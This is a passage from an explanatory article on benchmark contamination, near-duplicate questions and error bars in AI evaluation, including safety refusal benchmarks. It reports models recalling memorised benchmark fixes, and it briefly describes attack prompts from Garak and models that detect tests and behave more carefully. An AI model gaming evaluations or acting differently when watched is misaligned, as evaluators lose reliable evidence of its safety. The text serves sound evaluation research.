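Developers openly do something similar to what fine-tuning did for MuSR. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use the term "training on the test task" for a range of practices that use knowledge of the evaluation during training, such as adding questions and answers in a benchmark's format or choosing the mix of training data that gives the best benchmark results. They don't regard this as malpractice, since no test question has to appear in the data, but it makes models hard to compare.

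They tested 56 models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They then fitted this formula to the accuracy A:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is the amount of computation used to train the model, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices, and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation, which was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

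Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before testing on MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before testing on GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and θ was no longer distinguishable from zero. Fine-tuning only the older models produced a gap of similar size between models that had been fine-tuned and those that had not, and further fine-tuning of both groups closed it.

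Another of their tests helps separate practice from memory. Newer models at first had no unusual advantage over older ones on ARC (science questions) or HellaSwag (everyday reasoning), but one appeared when the researchers recast the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Memory of particular questions doesn't easily explain this, because only the format had changed.

The models in this study are now old. Preparing models equally also requires access to them and plenty of suitable data, and it means the score measures what a model can do after further training, not what it can do now. Still, the study shows that a large lead on a benchmark can come from training on similar questions, even if none of the test questions are in the training data.

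### Evidence from frontier models

The companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data, so the evidence about these models is less direct. The clearest case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real problems in public software. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on it.

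OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns to see what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original programmers' fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description never mentions, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning.

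This is contamination by original texts, so it is little evidence about semantic duplicates, and OpenAI did not estimate how much it had raised the scores. OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because of faulty marking. Of 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed, 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. The two problems make each other worse, because a model may be able to pass a test that requires something missing from the description only by remembering the fix.

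At the time, OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, not because of contamination. A benchmark's retirement is therefore not in itself evidence that models had trained on it.

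Other researchers have tried rewording questions for models whose training data they can't see. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, gave six models 100 MMLU questions and then versions that describe the key subjects indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell by 7 points, but an indirect description may make a question harder even for someone who has never seen the original. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, showed no drop. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a fault in the set-up. The study also estimates that contamination adds 3 to 5 points, but it calculates this by multiplying accuracy by the share of questions found online and by a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring the effect.

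In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a less direct test. They had copies of a model delete parts of a question, reword it and add noise, then gave the combined results to the same model to answer. Several models sometimes did better with these than with a faithful copy of the question, and the researchers suggest that the fragments triggered recall of the benchmark. That is possible, but imperfect versions of a question can also fill in each other's gaps, and with 100 questions a difference of a few points could be chance.

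There is also evidence that leaked questions matter less for large models than the fine-tuning experiments suggest. *The Contamination Paradox* cites Bordt et al. (2025), who found that test data in the training corpus had little or no effect on "overtrained" models, which have trained on far more text than is efficient for their size. Most frontier models are overtrained. This finding is compatible with the MuSR results, which came from duplicates in a small fine-tuning set that the models went through ten times. But the 10-point gain is not a reliable estimate for a frontier model whose duplicates are scattered through trillions of words.

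### When closeness to training data is the goal

Some researchers, including François Chollet, have pointed out that AI developers can try to include every common task in the training data instead of aiming for models that generalise to unfamiliar problems. A model that has practised nearly everything people ask for may be very useful even if it generalises poorly to other tasks.

Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this objection to their project is valid. They answer that developers should then say openly that the usual assumptions behind a test score don't hold. They add that even excellent interpolation between known examples may not be a practical substitute for handling new kinds of problems.

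The objection works well for MBPP, because many people ask models for short Python functions. It works less well when someone uses a benchmark to judge abilities that go beyond its questions. OpenAI tracked SWE-bench Verified in its framework for assessing how dangerous its models might become, where it matters whether a higher score reflects better programming or better recall of 500 public tasks. The objection also doesn't help in comparing two models if one was trained on more data close to the test questions.

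### Problems that nobody had solved

The most direct challenge to the idea that models succeed only near their training data is that they have solved open research problems. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using the links with the lowest total weight, where a link's weight might be its length. Their algorithm finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades.

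In "I've been drinking wine in my kitchen" (November 2026), Scott Aaronson quotes the three researchers as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the researchers verified, simplified and clarified its work. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), another paper on network algorithms, cites theirs and acknowledges help with some of its proofs from the same model and GPT-6 Astra.

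No corpus could have contained a published solution to this problem, so the model can't have recalled one. In this respect, a well-known open problem is a better holdout than any benchmark that developers have filtered. The result rules out the strong claim that language models can only retrieve and lightly adapt solutions from their training data. Spiesberger and colleagues don't make that claim. They describe benchmark gains as partly shallow and warn against reading their results as debunking model capabilities.

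We can't tell from a model's solution to an open problem how much of its benchmark score comes from training data close to the test questions. A model that devises a new algorithm can still score ten points higher on a set of murder mysteries because it trained on others from the same generator. A list of solved problems also leaves out the problems that the model tried and failed to solve, which a benchmark score would count.

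A result can be new even if it is close to earlier work in the corpus. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* cites an older randomized linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees and a linear-time method for checking whether a given tree is a minimum spanning tree. Human researchers also had both to build on, but for decades they hadn't found the deterministic algorithm.

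## Test questions close to one another: averages and error bars

Near-duplicate questions within a test can make a model's score much less certain than the same number of independent questions would. They don't help the model, because it isn't learning from the test as it goes.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much more scores vary when test questions resemble one another. The study used GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that fills templates of school arithmetic problems with different names and numbers. Qiu ran a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 20 variants of each of 250 templates, then repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems from the results. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when each test contained ten variants of each of ten templates. In both cases, the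 average score over many draws was within 0.7 points of the model's score on the whole collection, so the repetitive tests weren't biased upwards.

The usual error bars did not reflect this. A 95% confidence interval should include the true value in 95% of tests. For the tests with only ten templates, the ordinary interval was about as wide as before but included the true value 51% of the time.

Repeated questions shift the average when they are easier or harder than the rest. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 software repositories, some of which contribute many more tasks than others. When Qiu picked repositories with equal chances and then drew tasks from them, scores were 3 to 4 points lower than on the full set, because the large repositories counted for less. Changing the weights can also reorder a leaderboard. Ailem and colleagues found that it moved some models by up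 to five places. On a safety benchmark with many near-duplicate requests, such as AdvBench, the score depends heavily on how a model handles the repeated ones.

### The design effect

Suppose a test has n questions in groups of m, and each question's result has variance σ². If the results were independent, their total would have variance nσ². If two results in the same group have a correlation of ρ, each question also adds ρσ² for each of its m − 1 companions, which comes to n(m − 1)ρσ². Dividing the sum by n² gives the variance of the average:

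Var(average) = (σ²/n) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part before the brackets is the variance for independent questions. The part in brackets is the design effect, which Qiu credits to Leslie Kish's 1965 textbook on survey sampling. Pollsters need it when they interview several people in each street. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent questions that would give the same certainty.

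If a model scores 90% on a test of 500 questions in 100 groups of five, with ρ = 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4 and the effective sample size is 500/3.4, or about 147. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a score and its long-run average, is √(0.9 × 0.1/500), or 1.3 points, by the ordinary formula. Multiplying by √3.4 raises it to 2.5 points. The 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors either side of the score, widens from 87–93% to 85–95%.

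Adding more variants soon stops helping. A group of m questions is worth m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.6, the limit is 1.67, so 100 groups can't be worth more than 167 independent questions, even if each group contains a thousand variants.

Uneven groups reduce the effective sample size more than equal ones do. The formula still works if we replace m with Σm²/n, the size of the group that the average question belongs to. For a test with 400 unrelated questions and 100 rewordings of one more question, Σm²/n is 20.8, the design effect is 12.9, and the effective sample size is 39. Without the rewordings, it would be 400. The rewordings reduce precision because a fifth of the score now depends on what is nearly a single question. Counting them together as one question restores the lost precision, and it is the right correction unless that question makes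 up a fifth of the target population.

### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators rarely know ρ in advance, and their groups are rarely equal in size. Miller introduced them to clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that estimates the effect of grouping from the results themselves:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, sᵢ is the score on question i, and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. If the model tends to get related questions right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the results within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

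In the earlier ten-question benchmark with one question in six wordings, a model that can answer only that question scores 60%, with an ordinary standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or 15 points. The six wordings form 30 ordered pairs, and each pair contributes 0.4² = 0.16, for a total of 4.8, or 0.048 after dividing by 10². The clustered standard error is therefore √(0.024 + 0.048), or 27 points.

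Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic's models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, a set of school arithmetic problems in several languages. The last two columns of the table follow from the design effect, assuming for simplicity that all groups in a benchmark are the same size.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Effective sample size | Implied ρ |
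|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 3.05 | about 1,030 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 1.88 | about 710 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 1.10 | about 2,900 | 0.09 |

The correction can change whether one model appears to be better than another. In an invented comparison, Miller gives two models scores of 75.3% and 78.0% on MGSM. With ordinary standard errors, the gap is 2.1 times its own standard error, which is usually enough to call it significant. The ratio falls to 1.6 after allowing for the groups and for both models having answered the same questions.

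Similarity in meaning doesn't reliably predict ρ. The ten language versions of an MGSM problem ask the same thing, yet ρ is only about 0.28. Variants of one GSM-Symbolic template have different numbers and answers, yet Qiu found a ρ of 0.74. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because Qiu averaged 16 attempts at each problem, which removes much of the luck in a single answer. Models may also be better at arithmetic in some languages than in others. For SWE-bench tasks from the same repository, ρ was typically 0.037, but even a ρ that small has a noticeable effect when groups are large. A test of 40 tasks from two repositories was about as precise as one of 26 tasks drawn at random.

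Grouping questions by topic can produce a large ρ, but differences between topics make a score uncertain only if another version of the test might have a different mix, such as more algebra and less geometry. Qiu sorted MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, and found a ρ of 0.40. When each test contained all the problems from 12 randomly chosen combinations, scores varied widely, about as much as the design effect predicted. When every test had the same mix of combinations, the ordinary 95% interval included the true score 99% of the time.

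### Too few questions or too few groups

The ordinary and clustered formulas both rely on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed that the resulting intervals are too narrow on small tests. If a model answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%. In simulated tests of 100 independent questions, 95% intervals included the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

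For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated tests with grouped questions, in which each group had its own success rate scattered around the model's overall accuracy. Clustered standard errors gave the wrong coverage on small tests, and only a Bayesian analysis that included the groups had the right coverage at every size. The comparison favoured the Bayesian analysis because that analysis assumed the same distributions that had generated the data. When they generated data from different distributions, Bayesian coverage was generally still at least as good as that of the standard formulas.

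The number of groups matters as well as the number of questions, because a clustered standard error uses the groups in the test to estimate how much groups vary. Qiu tested a similar method, the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups many times and measures how much the score moves. On GSM-Symbolic, its 95% intervals included the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates and 85% with ten. On SWE-bench, the figure was 82% with four repositories and 53% with two. With one repository it was zero, because every resample drew the same repository.

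Qiu's remedy is to estimate ρ from earlier results and multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to 93–98% on GSM-Symbolic and 94–95% on SWE-bench, where the results of three earlier systems were enough. The remedy relies on the new model having a similar ρ, which isn't guaranteed, since ρ mostly ranged from 0.007 to 0.073 across 129 systems on SWE-bench. It failed for scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage of only 76% with ten templates.

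### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model estimates each group's success rate together with the spread of success rates across groups. It pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, more strongly for groups with few questions. This is called partial pooling. In the simplest version, the result from a group of m questions has a weight of mρ/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), and the overall average has the remaining weight. For a group of five with ρ = 0.6, the group's weight is 3/3.4, or 0.88. If an AI model got one of the five questions right and averages 90% overall, the estimate for the group is 0.88 × 20% + 0.12 × 90%, or about 28%.

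*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software for hierarchical models, developed at the UK AI Security Institute. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. The plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because more than five times as many were about reasoning. The hierarchical model estimated overall performance at about 66%, halfway between the two success rates, with an interval wide enough to include both.

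Luettgau and colleagues describe the halfway point as intuitive, but that depends on whether users care equally about coding and reasoning. Two domains also provide very little information about how much performance varies between domains, so the width of the overall interval must depend heavily on the analysts' prior assumptions about that variation.

NIST's *New Report*, which announced the publication by Keller and colleagues, describes a similar approach applied to 22 models on three benchmarks. The approach gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the simple average did, but it required more assumptions about the data. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average's intervals were too wide because they include uncertainty about which questions were chosen, and benchmark accuracy concerns only the benchmark's own questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on those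 questions without differing significantly on the wider population of similar ones.

### Prompts without group labels

These methods all require someone to say which questions belong together. Llewellyn and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute, tried to infer the groups from embeddings instead. They began by measuring how clustered existing benchmarks are, using the Hopkins statistic:

H = Σu / (Σu + Σw)

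Here w is the distance from a randomly chosen question to the nearest other question, and u is the distance from a random point in the embedding space to the nearest question. H is about 0.5 when the questions are scattered at random, because w and u are then similar, and it approaches 1 when the questions form tight clumps. Across 15 benchmarks and parts of benchmarks, H ranged from 0.61 for the copyright section of HarmBench, a safety benchmark, to 0.90 for the world history questions in MMLU.

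An H above 0.5 is weak evidence of near-duplicates. Random points in an embedding space tend to be far from any text, so H would probably exceed 0.5 for almost any collection of real questions, including unrelated ones. Comparing the test questions with independently written questions on the same subject would be more informative.

Llewellyn and colleagues then built a model that chooses the number of groups itself:

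1. Draw a possible number of groups at random.
2. Sort the prompts into that many groups by the similarity of their embeddings.
3. Estimate one success rate for each group, shared by all its prompts.
4. Average these rates, counting every group equally.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times, giving more weight to the groupings that best explain the results.

The method was tested on four sets of attack prompts from Garak, each containing 36 to 64 prompts. The attacks are meant to make a model print raw control codes that could disrupt other software, repeat a word forever, obey an instruction hidden in a translation task, or write code that calls for software packages that don't exist. Each set was run 25 times on Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, which are several years old and tiny by current standards. Both the success rates and the degree of clustering may differ for a current model with extensive safety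 training.

The groups that the method inferred contained 1.3 to 5.6 prompts on average. Using these groups to predict results on held-out prompts reduced the average error by 4–73%. The largest reduction was for the control-code attack on Mamba, where the choice of groups also affected which model appeared safer. The table shows that attack's estimated success rate, so lower is safer.

| Model | Every prompt counts equally | Groups from embeddings | Groups labelled by people |
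|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2.8B | 31% | 26% | 20% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 21% | 24% | 23% |

When every prompt counts equally, Mamba appears much more vulnerable than Pythia. Grouping prompts by their embeddings nearly removes the difference, and grouping them by human labels reverses it. Correcting for repetition clearly matters here, but the result depends on how similar prompts are grouped.

Llewellyn and colleagues treat the number of groups as the effective number of independent samples, but the two are equal only if ρ is 1. For the test of 500 questions in 100 groups, their count would imply that the ordinary method overstates the number of independent questions by a factor of 5, but the design effect gives a factor of 3.4.

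The assumption of one success rate per group is also doubtful, since on MGSM a model can get a question right in one version and wrong in another. Llewellyn and colleagues acknowledge that a future version could let success rates vary within groups. For now, their model can fit such differences only by splitting the group, so it may count near-duplicates as unrelated. This error works in the opposite direction from the previous one, so we can't tell whether 1.3 to 5.6 is too high or too low.

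The reductions in prediction error were measured in a test that resembles a random split. Llewellyn and colleagues used cross-validation and spread the prompts from each human-labelled group across the folds, so the training folds usually contained prompts similar to the held-out ones. The results show that grouping improves predictions for more prompts of a familiar kind, but not whether it does so for a new kind of attack.

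A correction for repeated prompts should normally widen the intervals, but in all the main results the grouped model's interval was narrower than the ordinary one. For the control-code attack on Mamba, using embeddings, it was 24–28% instead of 22–40%. With 25 runs of every prompt, the grouped model can estimate each group's success rate precisely, and it then averages over only the groups in the test. Its interval therefore mostly reflects random variation in those runs and leaves out the uncertainty about which kinds of attack were included.

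### What evaluators report

Software for clustered standard errors is readily available, but evaluators have to choose to use it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Metrics* documents the options in Inspect, the institute's evaluation software. Most scorers automatically report an ordinary standard error, and the evaluator has to specify the groups to get a clustered one. Inspect can also combine the Wilson interval with an effective sample size. The documentation's example groups the science benchmark GPQA by category. If the categories are subjects such as physics and chemistry, there are too few of them to estimate the standard error reliably, and the benchmark's designers may have fixed the mix of subjects rather than sampled it.

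AI companies often report much less. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) found that most error bars in the companies' charts extend only one standard error either side of the score, which gives about 68% confidence instead of 95%. It also found that many of the error bars have no clear label. Many other results have no error bars. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes reporting no uncertainty as part of the status quo in AI evaluation.

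Anthropic, where Miller argued for clustered standard errors, labelled some recent results "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Arawjo points out that this label leaves unclear whether the bars show clustered standard errors or confidence intervals. If the phrase means resampling the attempts at each problem, the bars reflect random variation in the model's answers, not in the choice of problems, so they don't account for related problems.

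The one report Arawjo found with 95% intervals came from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR also accounts for similarity between tasks. Its suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks (METR, 2026). Each task's weight is one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 20 counts about 4.5 times as much as a family with one task. This is a compromise between counting every task equally and counting every family equally. To calculate its intervals, METR resamples families, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task. It compares statistical models by testing their predictions on whole families left out of the fitting, which is a form of blocked validation.

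The resulting intervals are wide. In January 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR later analysed its modelling assumptions and concluded that the choice of tasks was probably the largest source of uncertainty in such estimates, ahead of the choice of statistical model.

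## Repeated requests in safety benchmarks

A refusal benchmark's score is the share of requests that the model refuses or, in some benchmarks, answers. Replies can be scored by a person, another language model or just a list of phrases.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) uses one of the simplest scorers, which counts a reply as a refusal if any of ten phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry", appears in its first 300 characters. This misjudges a model that apologises and then helps, so the paper also uses WildGuard, which classifies replies by their meaning. The two methods gave the same result for 97–99% of replies.

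With any scorer, every prompt has the same weight, even if twenty of them ask for the same thing.

### How repetitive the prompts are

AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, and HarmBench are among the most widely used safety benchmarks. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every prompt in each benchmark with every other. They called a prompt duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold, and unique otherwise. For comparison, they did the same with equally large samples of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K.

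At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's prompts were near-identical to another prompt, and at 0.99, over 11% still were. At 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of the arithmetic problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, but 16% of its prompts were still duplicated at 0.85, compared with 3.5% of the matching arithmetic sample.

The 0.85 figures probably exaggerate how often AdvBench repeats a request. Its prompts are mostly one-sentence commands with similar openings, so two of them can score as similar even if they concern different crimes. Arithmetic problems vary more in wording because each is a short story with its own characters and objects. The 0.95 figure is harder to attribute to similar wording alone, and it means that nearly half of the benchmark's prompts have a close copy.

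Requests may also repeat across benchmarks. Golchin and Wetter note that later benchmarks, including StrongREJECT, JailbreakBench and SORRY-Bench, used AdvBench and HarmBench as starting material. A model that does well on several of them has not necessarily passed several independent tests.

### Which way repetition moves the score

Golchin and Wetter argue that duplicates can make a model look safer than it is. They can also make it look more dangerous. Suppose a benchmark has 100 prompts, of which 60 are copies of one request and 40 are distinct, and that a model refuses 30 of those 40. The result depends on what it does with the copied request:

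| Copied request | Refusal rate over 100 prompts | Refusal rate over 41 distinct requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refused every time | 90% | 76% |
| Answered every time | 30% | 73% |

The model's behaviour on distinct requests is almost the same in both cases, but the raw score differs by 60 points. In general:

raw rate − rate per distinct request = (w − v)(a − b)

Here w is the copied request's share of the prompts (60/100) and v is its share of the distinct requests (1/41). The model refuses a fraction a of the copies and a fraction b of the other prompts (75% in this example). Repetition inflates the score only if the model refuses the repeated request more often than the others (a > b). If it refused 45 of the 60 copies, a would also be 75% and repetition would not change the score.

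For AdvBench, a and b may both be close to 100%. Lu and colleagues tested a model with only one billion parameters, and after a normal amount of training it refused 99.7% of AdvBench, or all but one or two prompts. Removing the duplicates can't change such a score much. Golchin and Wetter's 0.85 figure implies at least about 58 distinct requests (57 unique prompts and one very large group of duplicates), and two failures out of 58 would still leave a refusal rate of 97%.

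The duplicates have a larger effect on how low a failure rate a perfect score can establish. If a model refuses all of n unrelated requests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on requests of that kind is below about 3/n. This bound is about 0.6% for 520 requests and 5% for 58. A small effective sample size is a particular problem for safety benchmarks because developers often want to show that failures are rare.

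Removing duplicates wouldn't make AdvBench more like real misuse, either. Golchin and Wetter found that models refused far less often when requests lacked overtly alarming wording. That wording is common in AdvBench, so a deduplicated version would still be poor evidence of how models respond to users who phrase their requests more mildly.

### Does safety training on similar requests raise scores?

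Some of the requests developers use to teach a model to refuse are bound to resemble those in public benchmarks, so the model may do better on these benchmarks than on requests from elsewhere.

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026, and most of it consists of counts of overlapping prompts. Nobody seems to have repeated the murder-mystery experiment with a refusal benchmark. This would involve training a model on reworded versions of half the requests, then testing it on the other half and on a second benchmark.

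In an older example, the Allen Institute for AI searched its training data for prompts that shared long runs of text with its safety tests. According to *Tulu 3* (2024), the institute removed 1.1% of the safety dataset WildGuardMix, 0.7% of another safety dataset, WildJailbreak, and 5.4% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary users' conversations with chatbots. The share may be higher for WildChat because users paste in prompts that circulate online, and the same prompts may also end up in safety tests.

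The developers also tried embeddings, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a prompt on a similar subject, so they relied on shared runs of text. Reworded test prompts could therefore have stayed in the training data. *HARC* (2026), which presents a safety training method, has a similar gap. One training set in its comparisons shared topics but no exact prompts with the benchmarks, and a check for exact prompts doesn't show whether the shared topics raised the scores.

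When the Allen Institute left its safety data out of fine-tuning, the model's average safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other skills stayed about the same. The safety data worked, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the 18-point gain would carry over to requests unlike those in the data.

An experiment by Lu and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. They took a partly trained model and continued training one copy on ordinary web text and another on safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts. Both copies then received the same fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals. After this, the copy trained on safety text was no safer, refusing 88.2% of harmful requests compared with 89.5% for the other. Finally, both received the same training on general preference data, which made them refuse less. The table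 shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate fell.

| Benchmark | Prompts overlapping with the safety text | Loss after web text | Loss after safety text | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 2 of 520 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 28% |
| BeaverTails | 196 of 1,000 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 16% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 3 of 200 | 51.9 | 35.7 | 31% |

Lu and colleagues removed the overlapping BeaverTails prompts, 185 of which were exact matches, before calculating these losses. The remaining prompts were still close to the training data, because the safety text drew partly on the dataset behind BeaverTails. In proportion to the loss, BeaverTails gained the least from the safety text, though it should have gained the most if closeness to the benchmark explained the benefit.

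This suggests that the safety text affected refusals generally, but the experiment wasn't designed to test the effect of closeness to a benchmark. Both copies were trained on the same refusal examples, which are the part of a developer's data most likely to resemble a benchmark. The models were also tiny, and when Lu and colleagues started from a model that had already trained on about four trillion tokens (word fragments), the benefit shrank from about 9 points to 0.5.

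For classifiers that detect harmful prompts, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that 21.3% of one test set overlapped with the training data. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that detectors scored 2–3 points lower on prompts unlike those they had trained on.

### A hidden test set from the same pool

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark whose organisers keep its prompts secret so that nobody trains on them. MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops industry benchmarks, bought new prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm, from three main suppliers. It then drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool.

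Developers can use the first set for practice. A tenth of it is public, and MLCommons provides the rest on request. The second set determines a system's official grade and is confidential.

Secrecy prevents developers from copying the official prompts, but it doesn't make those prompts any less similar to the practice prompts. MLCommons let suppliers write several variants of a "seed" prompt, as long as the variants weren't essentially the same. A random draw can easily put some variants of a seed in the official set and others in the practice set. Suppose a seed has five variants across the two sets, and a given one is in the official set. Each of the other four has about an even chance of being in the practice set, so there is about a 94% chance, or 1 − (1/2)⁴, that at least one is. The chance that at least one is in the public tenth of the practice set is about 19%.

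The official set is therefore the hidden half of a random split. A system trained on the practice set could learn how these three suppliers phrase harmful requests, which could improve its official score more than its safety on other people's requests. MLCommons discourages techniques that raise the score without a matching gain in safety, and may exclude developers who use them. It also keeps reserve prompts to rotate into the official set as a check on overfitting. These could expose a system that had somehow memorised official prompts, but if they come from the same suppliers, they are much less likely to expose one that had adapted to the suppliers' style.

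The grading scale determines how much such an advantage would matter. A system's score is the percentage of its replies that are unsafe, and most grades depend on how that score compares with a reference system's. A system earns "Very Good" if its score is at most half the reference's, and "Good" if it is between half and one and a half times the reference's. Suppose the reference gives unsafe replies to 4% of prompts and a new system to 2.4%. The new system earns "Good" because its score is 0.6 times the reference's. If training on practice prompts removed a quarter of its failures, its score would fall to 1.8%, or 0.45 times the reference's, and it would earn "Very Good". If the reference's failures also fell by a quarter, the new system's grade would stay at "Good".

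The top grade, "Excellent", doesn't depend on the reference. It allows unsafe replies to at most 0.1% of prompts, or 12 out of 12,000, so a system could miss the grade by responding unsafely to 13 variants of a single seed.

Ghosh and colleagues list many ways a benchmark can fail, including test prompts that are too close to the training data or to each other. Developers may train on the sample prompts, or a benchmark may add prompts by making small changes to a few root prompts. For the second problem, one safeguard they list is stating the number of root prompts and templates. Anyone calculating error bars would also need to know which prompts came from which root.

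The similarity between practice and test prompts does little harm when it comes to scoring replies. MLCommons trained some of the scoring models on replies to practice prompts, which are a fair sample because these models only have to judge replies to prompts from the same pool. Even so, Ghosh and colleagues think that scoring mistakes are the largest source of error in the results.

### Swapping prompts and scorers

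In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much a safety score depends on the prompts and how much on the scorer. They chose five benchmarks that base their harm categories on AI companies' usage policies (HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions). Thirteen open models answered every prompt once, and each benchmark's scorer judged the replies to all five sets of prompts, giving 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer for each model.

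The scorers apply very different standards. JailbreakBench's requires specific harmful details to mark a reply as unsafe, while HarmEval's checks only whether the reply raises an ethical concern. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer treats almost any answer as unsafe, and it flagged 97% of the replies to that benchmark's prompts. StrongREJECT's scorer flagged about 45% of the same replies, and JailbreakBench's flagged about 12%.

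Changing the scorer generally affected results more than changing the prompts did. A model's unsafe rate typically had a standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across scorers when the prompts were fixed, compared with 9.9 points across sets of prompts when the scorer was fixed. The scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive rather than conclusive because their sample was small.

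They then left out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which barely distinguishes between models, and ranked the models under the remaining combinations. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places. Gemma 2, for example, was always among the three safest. Models in the middle moved much more, and one fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places. Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The average correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy.

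The 9.9-point figure doesn't isolate the effect of duplicates, because switching prompt sets changes the topics, wording and amount of repetition together, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell didn't separate their effects. Their results do show that removing duplicates can't make two safety scores comparable if the benchmarks use different definitions of "unsafe".

Repetition can also multiply a scorer's mistakes. Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that scorers often disagreed about replies that decline a request but explain the subject anyway. If a model replies this way to 60 copies of one request, a scorer that misjudges the first reply will probably misjudge most of the others. In a benchmark of 100 prompts, this could move the score by up to 60 points.

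### When a model recognises a test

A model can also get a better safety score if it detects that it is being tested and behaves more carefully than usual. This can happen even if the model saw no similar prompts in training, so removing near-duplicates wouldn't prevent it.

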